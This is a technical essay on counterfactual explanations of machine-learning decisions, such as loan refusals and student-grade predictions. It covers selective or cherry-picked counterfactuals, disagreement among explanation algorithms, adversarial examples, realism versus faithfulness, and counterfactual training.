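Wachter and colleagues say that if a counterfactual changes a person's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. But they don't take a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged as evidence that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

Their network for law students' grades illustrates both points. They asked what would have given each of five students an average prediction, which is a score of 0. With the MAD-scaled distance, the answers were:

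| Race | Grade average | Test score | Prediction | Change needed for an average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1 | 39.0 | 0.17 | test score of 34.0 |
| White | 3.7 | 48.0 | 0.54 | test score of 32.4 |
| Black | 3.3 | 28.0 | −0.77 | test score of 33.5, and white |
| Black | 2.4 | 28.5 | −0.83 | test score of 35.8, and white |
| White | 2.7 | 18.3 | −0.57 | test score of 34.9 |

All five predictions come from the same network. Someone who saw only the white students' counterfactuals would find no sign that the network uses race. Yet the last student has a better prediction than either black student, despite a far lower test score.

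A true counterfactual that includes a change of race does not by itself show that the model depends on race. The third student's counterfactual changes the test score as well. If the higher score would have been enough by itself, the counterfactual would still be true, but it would be no evidence about race. There is some reason to think the change of race was necessary, because Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with each value of race and kept the closer result. Running the network on a black student with the same grades and a test score of 33.5 would show whether it was.

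A lender can also give a true counterfactual that leaves out race or sex, even when a different race or sex would have reversed the decision. Asher and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a woman who earns €50,000 and tells her that she would have got it with €100,000. This is true, but she would also have got it with her actual salary if she had been a man. They call such a decision overdetermined, meaning that more than one minimal change would have reversed it. Barocas and colleagues worry that counterfactuals are especially likely to hide this kind of dependence because they favour features that people can easily change. If the search is not allowed to alter race or sex, no counterfactual it finds can reveal that the model uses them.

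### When selection becomes misrepresentation

Defenders of counterfactuals can reply that every explanation is selective. In an example from Asher and colleagues, someone who says that a glass would have broken if they had dropped it doesn't mention the hard floor or gravity. Giving people many more counterfactuals would also be risky for lenders, since Barocas and colleagues warn that outsiders could reconstruct the model from enough of them.

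The reply is sound as a defence of brevity. But people already know about floors and gravity, so they can fill in what the speaker leaves out. Loan applicants don't know the lender's model. They may assume that more income is always better, that features nobody mentioned don't matter, or that race played no part. (How often people actually draw such conclusions is a question for experiments.)

By a reasonable test, a lender misrepresents its model if it can foresee that applicants will draw a particular conclusion and knows that the part of the model it left out makes that conclusion false. Under this test, the lender can give the £36,000 counterfactual without saying how much weight the model puts on debt. But if it leaves out the exception for high earners, it misrepresents the model, even though the counterfactual is true. It could fix this with one sentence: "With the same debt and time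 in your job, any income from £36,000 to £40,000 would have been enough."

Barocas and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a careful borrower wants a loan only at a low interest rate. The lender tells her that a higher income would get her a loan, but not that the loan would have a high interest rate. She may conclude that no better rate is available, even though paying off debt might have got her one.

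Asher and colleagues propose a more demanding standard. They assume that people ask for an explanation because a decision surprised them, and that they were surprised because they had overlooked a feature that matters or were wrong about the values required. A "fair and adequate" set of counterfactuals has to correct that misunderstanding and expose any prejudicial factor that affected the person. The bank in their example would have to tell the woman that a man with her salary would have got the loan.

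They also work out how hard it is to get such an answer from an unwilling bank. If the woman can only keep asking for another counterfactual, the bank can hold back the relevant ones, and in the worst case she has to go through exponentially many. If she can instead claim that her salary should have been enough, and the bank has to supply whatever condition is missing, the number of questions she needs grows only in proportion to the number of counterfactuals in a fair and adequate answer.

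## Many true counterfactuals and the choice among them

A bank can withhold a revealing counterfactual only if it has another to give, and it nearly always has many. In the loan example, three single changes each bring the applicant's score to exactly 30, and so does any blend of them. Making a third of each change, for instance, would mean £2,000 more income, £1,000 less debt and eight more months in the job, for a score of 32 − 10 + 8 = 30. Many other changes would take the score above 30, and those are counterfactuals too.

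The lender, or whoever wrote its software, selects one of these counterfactuals through choices that the loan formula doesn't determine: how to measure distance, whether to favour changes to fewer features, which features the search may change, and where the search starts.

### How the settings decide

With median absolute deviations of 8 for income, 2 for debt and 3 for years in the job, the smallest change was two more years in the job, at a distance of 0.67. An extra £6,000 of income came second, at 0.75. Suppose the lender recalculates the deviations from a newer batch of applicants whose incomes vary more, and the figure for income rises from 8 to 12. The distance for the income change falls to 6/12 = 0.5, making it the nearest, even though the model and its decisions have not changed. The income change becomes the nearest once the deviation for income passes 9, because 6/9 equals the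 0.67 for two more years.

Other reasonable settings give other answers:

| How the lender chooses | What the applicant hears |
|---|---|
| Scaled distance, income deviation of 8 | two more years in the job |
| Scaled distance, income deviation of 12 | £6,000 more income |
| Smallest percentage change in the applicant's own figures | £6,000 more income (20%, against 50% for debt and 100% for years) |
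| Fewest features changed | any of the three, since they tie |
| Scaled distance, income deviation of 8, time in the job held fixed | £6,000 more income |
| Only debt may change | £3,000 less debt |

Every answer in the right-hand column is a true counterfactual.

Because the loan score is a weighted sum, the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed ends in the same place wherever it starts, leaving the exception aside. With a neural network, the starting point can matter, and some software relies on chance even more. One version of DiCE replaces a randomly chosen feature with the value from a past case and checks whether the decision changes. If it never does, the software tries two features at a time, then three, stopping at the first success.

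### One network, three distances

The network for law students' grades shows how far apart the answers can be. For the white student with a grade average of 3.7 and a test score of 48.0, an average prediction meant a weaker record. With race held to valid values, Wachter and colleagues got:

| Distance | Grade average | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| (actual record) | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared differences, unnormalised | −1.6 | 45.9 |
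| Squared differences, normalised by standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute differences, divided by the MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

A grade average of −1.6 is impossible, but it is close under the unnormalised distance, which gives one grade point the same weight as one test point although grades vary much less than test scores. The squared distance from the actual record is 5.3² + 2.1² = 32.5 to the first answer and 0.2² + 14.9² = 222 to the second, nearly seven times as much.

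The choice of distance also affected whether the counterfactual changed the student's race. Wachter and colleagues first let the search give race any value, including meaningless fractions. With the unnormalised distance, the search moved this student nine tenths of the way from white to black and hardly changed the grades or the test score, while with the MAD-scaled distance it didn't change race at all. A complete change of race adds only 1 to the unnormalised squared distance, so a counterfactual in which the student is black was probably much nearer than the one in the table, which keeps race the same. Confirming this would require running the network on that input.

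### How much the algorithms disagree

A provider can also get a different counterfactual by switching software. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how much freedom this gives. They trained a neural network and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on each of 40 datasets with two possible outcomes. For 200 cases per dataset, they ran ten counterfactual algorithms on both models, along with SHAP and a method called Anchors, which produces if-then rules. They generated 192,000 explanations in all. Four of the ten counterfactual algorithms were versions of NICE, which Brughmans and Martens had helped to develop, so the selection is less varied than the number ten suggests.

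In one case, the model predicted that a 26-year-old widow earned less than $50,000. One algorithm found no counterfactual for her. Two versions of NICE changed only her capital gains, from $0 to $8,614. Another algorithm changed her race, marital status, age and occupation, among other things, and another changed her sex. If a bank used such a model for loan decisions, it could keep race and sex out of its explanation by using NICE.

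Brughmans and colleagues summarised the provider's freedom with two figures for each case:

- **Feature exclusion** is the share of features that at least one of the explanations leaves out. Across the ten counterfactual algorithms, it averaged 99.6% for both kinds of model.
- **Feature span** is the share of features that at least one of the explanations includes. It averaged 62.1% for the random forests and 63.3% for the neural networks.

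So a provider with all ten algorithms could keep almost any single feature out of an explanation, and could put most features in. The first figure, 99.6%, is high partly because a short counterfactual leaves out most features anyway. It also counts features one at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that a provider who wants to avoid both race and sex will find one algorithm that leaves out both. The second figure partly reflects algorithms that change many features. GeCo changed about 74% of the features on average, while the sparsest version of NICE changed about 15%. A provider who wants to blame a particular feature may therefore have to mention many others with it.

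Different aims explain some of the disagreement, since six of the algorithms look for realistic inputs and the other four only for close ones. But algorithms with the same aim disagreed too. DiCE and one version of NICE both look for close counterfactuals, yet each left unchanged more than half of the features the other changed. The amount of disagreement depended heavily on the dataset, with feature spans from about 20% to 100%, but hardly at all on the type of model.

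### What a provider can do with the choice

Barocas and colleagues warned that the power to choose among true counterfactuals lets decision makers mislead without saying anything false. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an outsider could detect this. It defines cherry-picking as giving a counterfactual that isn't the best one available by the provider's own criterion.

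A provider can hide a model's use of gender by choosing the selection criterion after seeing the counterfactuals. In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Of the five counterfactuals the lender has found, the one with the fewest changes makes her a man who earns €28,000. To avoid revealing this, the lender switches to a scaled distance. The nearest counterfactual then gives her a permanent job, one more year of age and an income of €26,000, at a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the first. Both criteria are standard, and an auditor who sees only the second result has no grounds for complaint.

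Hinns and colleagues then simulated an audit on census income data. The provider ran DiCE with ten random seeds and, where possible, avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor could rerun everything. If the provider claimed that it chose the closest counterfactual, the auditor could see that closer ones existed. A claim that it chose the counterfactual with the fewest changes was harder to disprove. The first ten cases showed no violations, and the auditor had to check 100 to find eight in which a counterfactual with fewer changes had been available.

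An auditor without the seeds has even less evidence. Hinns and colleagues made 100 comparisons between DiCE runs that could change any feature and runs that could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of them, the restricted runs changed fewer features on average. The restriction can make the search easier, so a provider who uses it to hide something may produce explanations that score better on the usual measures of quality.

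Even someone who reruns the software exactly cannot tell which other seeds, distances or algorithms the provider tried and dropped. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing these choices in advance, preferably for a whole industry. Our lender might, for instance, have to use seeds picked by a regulator and deviations calculated from a particular year's applicants. Brughmans and colleagues suggest that providers document their choices about the training data, the model and the explanation software, and submit them to a third party, since a provider can influence the explanation at any of these stages.

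*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows that a company can also build deception into the model itself. It can train a model for which standard searches find equally demanding counterfactuals for, say, men and women, but find much easier ones for men after a slight change to their data. An auditor who relied on the counterfactuals for the original data would conclude that the model treated both groups alike.

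Cherry-picking matters less to auditors who can run the model on any input, because they can test whether changing only the applicant's recorded sex would have reversed a refusal. An applicant who has only the lender's letter can't run that test.

### Giving several counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues thought that a varied set of counterfactuals would often be more helpful than the single closest one. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE to produce such sets. Its original version searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ at once by minimising

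(1/k) Σᵢ miss(cᵢ) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)).

The first two terms serve the same purpose as in the search for a single counterfactual, and the third rewards variety. K is a table of the similarities between the counterfactuals, and its determinant, det(K), shrinks towards zero as any two of them become alike. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². In the loan example, with the original deviations, incomes of £36,000 and £37,000 are 0.125 apart, so s = 0.89 and the determinant is 0.21. An income of £36,000 and a debt of £3,000 are 2.25 apart, so s = 0.31 and the determinant is 0.91. DiCE would favour the second pair unless the extra distance from the applicant outweighed the gain in variety.

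Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets, one on income, one on reoffending and two on credit, generating sets of up to ten counterfactuals per case. Nearly all of the counterfactuals were valid and distinct at every set size, whereas simpler methods produced more duplicates and failures as the sets grew. The trade-off for this variety was that DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the actual case than those from methods that optimized only for closeness.

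They also estimated how much a set of counterfactuals conveys about the model's behaviour. In place of a human reader, they used a simple program that had only the actual case and the counterfactuals, and predicted that any new input would get the same decision as the nearest of these. They compared its predictions, and those of LIME's linear model, with the decisions of the model being explained on 1,000 random inputs around each case. They scored both by F1, which combines precision (the share of inputs predicted to get the target decision that did get it) and recall (the share of inputs that got the target decision that were predicted to get it). On the income data, with four counterfactuals and inputs close to the case, DiCE's sets scored 0.44 and LIME scored 0.19.

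This is better than LIME's result, but 0.44 is still low on a scale that runs to 1. LIME did better in at least one setting, on the LendingClub data with ten counterfactuals. The scores improved quickly with the first few counterfactuals, and two may have given most of the benefit. Sets from methods without the variety term usually scored about as well as DiCE's, so the gain seems to come more from having several counterfactuals than from making them diverse. People may generalise from examples quite differently from this program.

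Researchers have since proposed many other ways to build sets. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 33 methods and found that they define diversity differently. Some look for inputs that are far apart, some for different kinds of action, and some for different compromises between goals such as closeness and realism. An applicant who is told "£36,000" and "£40,000" has two different inputs but only one kind of action. Many of the methods eventually produce near-repeats when asked for more counterfactuals. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) keeps a determinant like DiCE's and adds terms for realism. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) recommends running several good algorithms and pooling their results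 to make use of the differences between them.

### What a set still can't do

No set of counterfactuals for our applicant can reveal the loan model's exception. The rival lender without the exception approves everyone the first lender approves, so every true counterfactual the first lender could give this applicant is also true of the rival's model. To reveal the exception, the first lender would have to mention an input that it still refuses.

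In other respects, a set can reveal more than the lender wants. Each of the three single changes moves the applicant exactly onto the decision boundary, and three such points determine a flat surface. A competitor who guessed that the score was a weighted sum could work out from one applicant's letter that £3,000 of debt counts as much as £6,000 of income or two years in the job, which gives the whole boundary apart from the exception. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that counterfactuals can let people steal or game a proprietary model. A lender can't fully avoid this by choosing a better set, because information that helps an applicant understand the model also helps a competitor copy it.

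The length of a full list of counterfactuals is another problem. A model with 20 features has 20 single features and 190 pairs of features that could be changed. Brughmans and colleagues worry that a full list would defeat the purpose of explaining the decision, and Mothilal and colleagues left the question of "choice overload" to future work. Neither group measured whether longer lists are harder to use. Laugel and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which people understood a classifier better, and were more satisfied, when they got several explanations. Summarising the counterfactuals would shorten the list, but Brughmans and colleagues point out that the summarising algorithms may disagree as well.

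The best reason to give several counterfactuals is Rudin's point that the lender doesn't know which change would be easiest for the applicant. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) likewise treats suggested changes only as candidates.

In the loan example, a short list can work even when the lender doesn't know which changes an applicant would find easiest. Suppose the effort each change takes is proportional to its size: a for each £1,000 of extra income, b for each £1,000 of debt repaid and c for each extra year in the job. The three single changes then take 6a, 3b and 2c. A blend takes a weighted average of these amounts, so it can't take less effort than the easiest single change. A list of the three single changes therefore includes an easiest option for every applicant, whatever the values of a, b and c.

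The argument fails when effort isn't proportional to the size of a change. If a £3,000 raise is easy to get and a £6,000 raise is impossible, the best plan may be to take the smaller raise and stay another year, and a list of single changes omits that plan. If the decision boundary is curved, a combination of changes can take the least effort even when effort is proportional. The lender could ask applicants how hard each change would be before searching for counterfactuals, and DiCE accepts weights and limits for individual features, but applicants may not know how hard a change is until they try it.

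### "A reason" and "the reason"

Different counterfactuals for the same decision can all be true as pointwise claims about the model. "With an income of £36,000 you would have got the loan" and "with a debt of £3,000 you would have got the loan" are both true of the same applicant. But if two surrogates predict different decisions for the same applicant, at least one is inaccurate. Brughmans and colleagues say that disagreement between counterfactuals "does not mean any explanation is wrong", and take it as a sign that one explanation can't capture the full complexity of a decision.

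Applicants can't check a claim about "the smallest change" unless the lender tells them how it measures size. Otherwise, they will probably use their own idea of what counts as small.

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant, and changing any one of income, debt or time in the job would have been enough to reverse the decision. The lender can truthfully call income "a reason" for the refusal, but calling it "the reason" is false on its natural reading, because that suggests income was decisive in a way that the other two were not. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) attributes the disagreement between explanation methods partly to the fact that a "true internal reason" for a model's decision generally doesn't exist.

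In some cases, though, a lender can accurately call one factor "the reason" for a refusal. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an unpaid court judgment, and an applicant with such a judgment meets every other requirement. Removing the judgment is then enough to reverse the refusal, and every counterfactual must include that change, whatever distance, algorithm or random seed the lender uses. For a real model, the lender could confirm with one run that removing the judgment is enough. It would also have to show that no change that keeps the judgment, however large, would reverse the refusal, which is an even stronger claim than that a counterfactual is the nearest.

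## Counterfactual inputs unlike any real case

So far, every counterfactual for our loan applicant has described someone who could exist. The search for the smallest change doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't check whether the inputs it finds ever occur.

Another refused applicant earns £20,000, owes £2,000 and has been in the job for one year, which gives a score of 20 − 4 + 3 = 19. If only debt may change, the search returns a debt of −£3,500, which raises the score to 20 + 7 + 3 = 30. Running the model confirms that it approves this input, so the pointwise claim is true, but no such applicant could exist. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a bank tells a customer that getting credit would take a negative income.

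The lender can rule out negative debts with one line of code, but unrealistic combinations of values are harder to exclude. Some applicants are 19 years old and some have spent twelve years in the same job, but probably no applicant fits both descriptions. Because features depend on each other, realistic inputs fill only a small part of the input space. Researchers call this part the data manifold. The smallest change that turns a rejection into an approval can easily produce an input outside it.

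Images can depart from real cases in far more directions. Suppose a model scores a 28 × 28 image of a digit by a weighted sum of its 784 pixels, where black is 0, white is 1 and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. Turning one pixel from black to white changes the score by 0.1. Shifting every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that raises the score changes it by 784 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 1.57, and a person would hardly see the difference. This second change is also smaller in straight-line distance, at 0.56 compared with 1.

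### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. In one well-known case, a classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that attackers can find such inputs by solving the same optimisation problem that yields counterfactuals. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) describes it as an apparent paradox that one procedure seems to explain the model and the other only to fool it, if the two are formally equivalent. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and proved upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

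Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples have different aims. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that an attacker usually wants a change nobody can see, while an explanation should change few features and change them visibly. Freiesleben identifies two formal differences. A counterfactual should be as close to the original input as possible, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough. An adversarial example must also be misclassified, which a counterfactual need not be.

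He illustrates this with a loan form that asks about pets. A rejected applicant learns that she would have been approved with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. She could instead trick the system into approving her by claiming two more pets than she has, which the bank is unlikely to check. Her actual circumstances would be the same, so if the refusal was correct, the approval would be a mistake.

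Misclassification is a workable test when a person can check the correct label by looking, as with a picture of a turtle. It is much harder to apply to lending, because nobody can observe whether an imaginary applicant would have repaid. The counterfactual "with two more pets you would have got the loan" is true of the model even though it would be poor advice to the applicant, and the bank should want to know that its model's decisions depend on pets.

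### Counterfactuals connected to real cases

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, proposed a way to separate counterfactuals that rest on training data from those that exploit an accident of the model. They call a counterfactual justified if there is a training case for which all of the following hold:

- The model classifies the training case correctly.
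- The training case and the counterfactual get the same decision.
- A continuous path leads from one to the other without crossing the decision boundary.

Suppose a small flaw makes the lender's model also approve anyone with an income between £29,000 and £31,000, a debt between £5,000 and £5,500, and between 1.5 and 2.5 years in the job. The highest score in this pocket is 31 − 10 + 7.5 = 28.5, so the model refuses everyone just outside it. Our applicant could get into the pocket by paying off £500 of debt. But if no past borrower was in it, that counterfactual is unjustified, because every path to a real borrower who repaid passes through inputs that the model refuses.

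The definition misses some flaws of this sort. If the model had the broader quirk described earlier, it would approve anyone with a debt between £5,000 and £5,500. A path would then connect the same counterfactual to people earning £36,000, whom the formula approves anyway. The counterfactual would count as justified, although the flaw is just as arbitrary.

Nobody can check every point on a path, so Laugel and colleagues replace it with a chain of inputs that all get the same decision, each within a small distance ε of the next. Their test for a case x works like this:

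1. Find a₀, the nearest training case that belongs to another class and that the model classifies correctly. Draw a ball around x that just reaches a₀.
2. Fill the ball with random inputs and run the model on each. Set ε to the largest gap between any of these inputs and its nearest neighbour.
3. Among the inputs that get the same decision as a₀, link any two that are less than ε apart. Every input that a chain connects to a₀ is justified.
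4. For any group still unconnected, sample a wider shell that reaches the next nearest training case, and look for links again. Repeat until the group joins a training case or stops growing. If it never joins one, it is unjustified.

They ran this on four low-dimensional datasets, mostly with a random forest of 200 trees. Then they selected the vulnerable cases, in which at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified, and checked what three search methods (HCLS, Growing Spheres and LORE) returned for them.

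| Dataset and model | Cases with any unjustified counterfactual nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that were unjustified | Returned counterfactuals that were justified, vulnerable cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 0.05% | 63–70% |
| Half-moons (synthetic), random forest | 37% | 7.0% | 67–83% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 16.0% | 84–100% |
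| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 6.1% | 93–100% |
| Reoffending, random forest | 81% | 26.6% | 94–98% |

Between 29% and 81% of cases had an unjustified counterfactual nearby, but a case counts even if it has only one tiny pocket of them. The reoffending data had the most pockets, yet in its vulnerable cases the search methods returned a counterfactual from a pocket at most 6% of the time. LORE, which is designed to change as few features as possible, did at least as well as the other two methods on every dataset.

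The iris figures are inconsistent. If the average unjustified share was 0.05%, with the standard deviation of 0.04 that Laugel and colleagues report, no flower in the test set could have reached the 25% share needed to count as vulnerable. One of the numbers is probably a misprint. Excluding iris raises the lowest justified share only from 63% to 67%.

The choice of model also matters. Logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals, because each of its two decisions covers one connected region. Laugel and colleagues mention ongoing experiments suggesting that adversarial examples pass their test. If so, the test can find isolated regions in small tabular datasets but won't distinguish explanations from adversarial attacks on an image classifier.

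A counterfactual can also be connected to real cases while lying far from all of them. In their workshop paper, Laugel and colleagues therefore add a proximity score, which divides the distance between the counterfactual and the nearest real case of its class by the distance between that real case and its own nearest neighbour. For one iris flower, the counterfactual found by Growing Spheres scored 0.82, about as close to the data as real flowers are to each other, while the one found by HCLS scored 12.98.

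### A flaw in the model is still a fact about it

Laugel and colleagues describe unjustified counterfactuals as artefacts of the classifier, and say that an explanation unrelated to any existing medical case would be useless or even dangerous to a physician. One reply is that an artefact of the model is still a fact about the model. If the lender's model has the pocket, it would approve our applicant with a debt of £5,500. An explanation that avoided the pocket because no real borrower had been in it would make the model look more sensible than it is.

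Their complaint is therefore about how well the explanation fits the world. They object that post-hoc methods can't guarantee explanations "faithful to the original data", and conclude that no satisfactory method yet produces explanations faithful to both the classifier and the data. A hospital that discovered such an artefact would learn something important about its diagnostic tool, but not about the disease.

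"Artefact" may not always be the right word. Freiesleben reviews several rival theories of why adversarial examples exist. One is that they lie in regions that real data rarely reach. Another is that many models are nearly linear, so tiny changes add up, as in the pixel example. A third, from Ilyas and colleagues, is that they come from patterns in the training data that predict the class well but that people don't use. If the third is right, a counterfactual that looks like noise to us may show that the model is using real evidence.

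The reply has a limit, because the pocket is a real feature of the model but a bad guide to the rest of it. An applicant can overshoot the pocket, as with the exception for high earners. Paying off £1,500 instead of £500 gives a score of only 30 − 9 + 6 = 27, and the model rejects the application.

Whether image quality or faithfulness to the model matters more depends on who is using the explanation. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for people who want to find and repair a model's flaws, a poor-quality image that correctly shows which features the classifier uses is more useful than a beautiful one that doesn't.

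### When a second model supplies the realism

Methods that aim for realistic counterfactuals usually train a generative model on the data and use it to restrict the search. REVISE, for example, uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each case into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. REVISE searches over the codes instead of the original features, so it only considers inputs that the autoencoder can produce.

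Using a generator introduces a surrogate again, though this one imitates the data rather than the classifier. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a debt of £3,000 or less and ignores everything else. Among its past applicants, nearly everyone with so little debt earned about £38,000. A generator trained on those applicants might raise our applicant's income from £30,000 to £38,000 as well as lowering the debt to £3,000. The model approves that input, so the counterfactual is true, but the rise in income comes from the generator's training data and has no effect on the decision. A search without the generator would have changed only the debt.

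Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, where they trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces in which sex almost perfectly predicted hair colour. An existing generative method, the diffusion autoencoder (DAE), changed hair colour, sex and makeup at once, so a viewer could not have told which of them the classifier relied on. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) also warns that generative methods often give explanations that don't match the classifier's decision logic.

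A better generator doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains time-series models, warns that a more powerful generator can raise explanations' faithfulness scores while making those scores less meaningful. Its own generator's uncertainty estimates were badly off on the kinds of data where the explanations scored as most faithful.

### Faithfulness to what the model has learned

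Altmeyer and colleagues tried to get realism without the second model. They start with an image of a handwritten nine and a simple neural network that recognises digits with over 90% accuracy, and use three methods to turn the nine into a seven:

- The search of Wachter and colleagues returns an image almost indistinguishable from the original nine.
- A method by Schut and colleagues, which looks for inputs the model classifies with high confidence, returns something that looks like an adversarial example.
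- REVISE returns an image that looks much more like a seven.

The network gives all three images a very high probability of being a seven, so they all have full fidelity. Fidelity therefore can't determine which best explains the network. The REVISE image is the most convincing, but it depends on the autoencoder as well as the network.

Altmeyer and colleagues propose judging whether a counterfactual is faithful by what the model has learned about the target class, in this case sevens. They call a counterfactual plausible if it comes from p(x | y⁺), the true distribution of the target class, and faithful if it comes from p_θ(x | y⁺), the model's learned version of that distribution, where θ stands for the model's weights.

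An ordinary classifier doesn't output such a distribution, so they borrow a construction from energy-based modelling. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. They define the energy of an input for the target class, E(x | y⁺), as minus the logit of that class, and treat inputs with low energy as typical of the class. To draw samples, they start from a random input and repeat the step

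xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ − (ε²/2) ∇E(xⱼ | y⁺) + ε rⱼ.

The middle term moves the input towards lower energy, and rⱼ is random noise that keeps the runs from all ending at the same place. After many steps, the results approximate the distribution of inputs the model has learned for the class. The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual is its average distance from these samples. Its implausibility is calculated the same way, using real training cases from the target class instead of the samples.

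Their search method, ECCCo, minimises

miss(x′) + λ₁ d(x, x′) + λ₂ E(x′ | y⁺) + λ₃ Ω(x′).

The first two terms are the familiar ones for reaching the target and staying close to the original input. The third penalises high energy. The last penalises uncertainty, which ECCCo measures by conformal prediction, a technique that uses held-out cases to work out which labels are credible for a given input. The penalty is high when several labels are credible.

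They tested ECCCo on eight datasets. One comparison used Californian housing data and two kinds of model, both of which combine several networks. The first was an ensemble of ordinary neural networks. The second was an ensemble of joint energy models, which are trained to generate realistic inputs as well as to classify them. Lower scores are better:

| Method | Unfaithfulness, ordinary networks | Implausibility, ordinary networks | Unfaithfulness, joint energy models | Implausibility, joint energy models |
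|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Schut and colleagues' method | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

On the ordinary networks, ECCCo was the most faithful method and by far the least realistic. Altmeyer and colleagues consider this the right result, because the counterfactuals should look odd if what the model has learned about the class is odd. On the joint energy models, ECCCo became nearly as realistic as REVISE, and REVISE became just as faithful as ECCCo. A variant of ECCCo that searches a compressed version of the data did better still, scoring 1.28 for unfaithfulness and 0.60 for implausibility. On the handwritten digits, the differences in unfaithfulness were tiny. On the simple network, for example, ECCCo scored 0.243 and the plain search scored 0.247.

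ECCCo has a built-in advantage on this score because it pushes its counterfactuals towards low energy, and the procedure that generates the samples used to define the score does the same. The results show that ECCCo achieves what it was designed for, but they can't show that this definition of faithfulness captures how the model decides.

### Classifiers that never modelled their inputs

The energy construction comes from *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019). Adding the same number to all of a classifier's logits leaves its predictions unchanged, and that number can differ for each input. Standard classifiers don't use this freedom. Grathwohl and colleagues used it to represent a distribution over inputs, which the network learns through an extra term in its training objective.

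Ordinary training has no such term. It rewards correct probabilities, and those depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose two networks both compute the loan score s (leaving the exception aside). One has a logit of s − 30 for approval and 0 for refusal. The other has 0 for approval and 30 − s for refusal. They give every applicant exactly the same probability of approval, but their energies have nothing in common:

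- In the first network, the energy of approval is 30 − s. It keeps falling as income rises, so the sampler drifts towards ever richer applicants and never settles.
- In the second network, the energy of approval is 0 everywhere, so the sampler wanders at random.

A counterfactual could therefore be faithful to one network and unfaithful to the other, even though no applicant, auditor or court could tell the two networks' decisions apart.

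The part of the logits that differs here cancels out before it can affect the decision, so the definition is strange to require an explanation of the decision to match it. This is so even if faithfulness is supposed to concern how a model reaches its outputs, which can differ between two networks with the same outputs. The definition may also cause problems in practice, since Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots on the energy term unless they regularise it properly.

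The definition makes sense for joint energy models, whose training gives the energy a meaning. That training slightly lowered accuracy for Grathwohl and colleagues, whose model correctly classified 92.9% of a standard set of small photographs, against 95.8% for a conventional network. For an ordinary classifier, a poor faithfulness score could mean that the counterfactual is misleading, or only that training never fixed the energy used to compute the score.

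### Changing the model instead of the explanation

If realistic counterfactuals depend on what the model has learned, another option is to teach the model differently. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals during training and use them in two ways. Finished counterfactuals serve as a contrast to real cases: training lowers the energy of real cases in the target class and raises the energy of the counterfactuals, until the two become hard to tell apart. Unfinished ones, which the search has changed only slightly, serve as adversarial examples that the model must learn to give their original label. (Here the size of the change makes an input adversarial, not misclassification as in Freiesleben's account.)

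They compared this with ordinary training on nine datasets. Counterfactuals for the new models were on average about 16% closer to real cases of the target class. The improvement was almost 60% on one synthetic dataset and roughly 10% on three of the four real tabular datasets. There was no measurable improvement on the fourth, which had many categorical features. The new models were also much more robust to adversarial attacks, mostly without losing accuracy on normal inputs.

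The method can also make a model rely less on features that people can't change, such as age. With those features held fixed, the changes needed for a different decision shrank by 18% on average. On one credit dataset they shrank by 66%, but on another they grew by 18%, probably because realistic changes tend to be larger. Searches also failed more often. On the census income data, the share of searches that reached the target decision fell from 99% to 68%. *Counterfactual Training* attributes this to training that removes easy but unrealistic solutions, and suggests running the search for longer.

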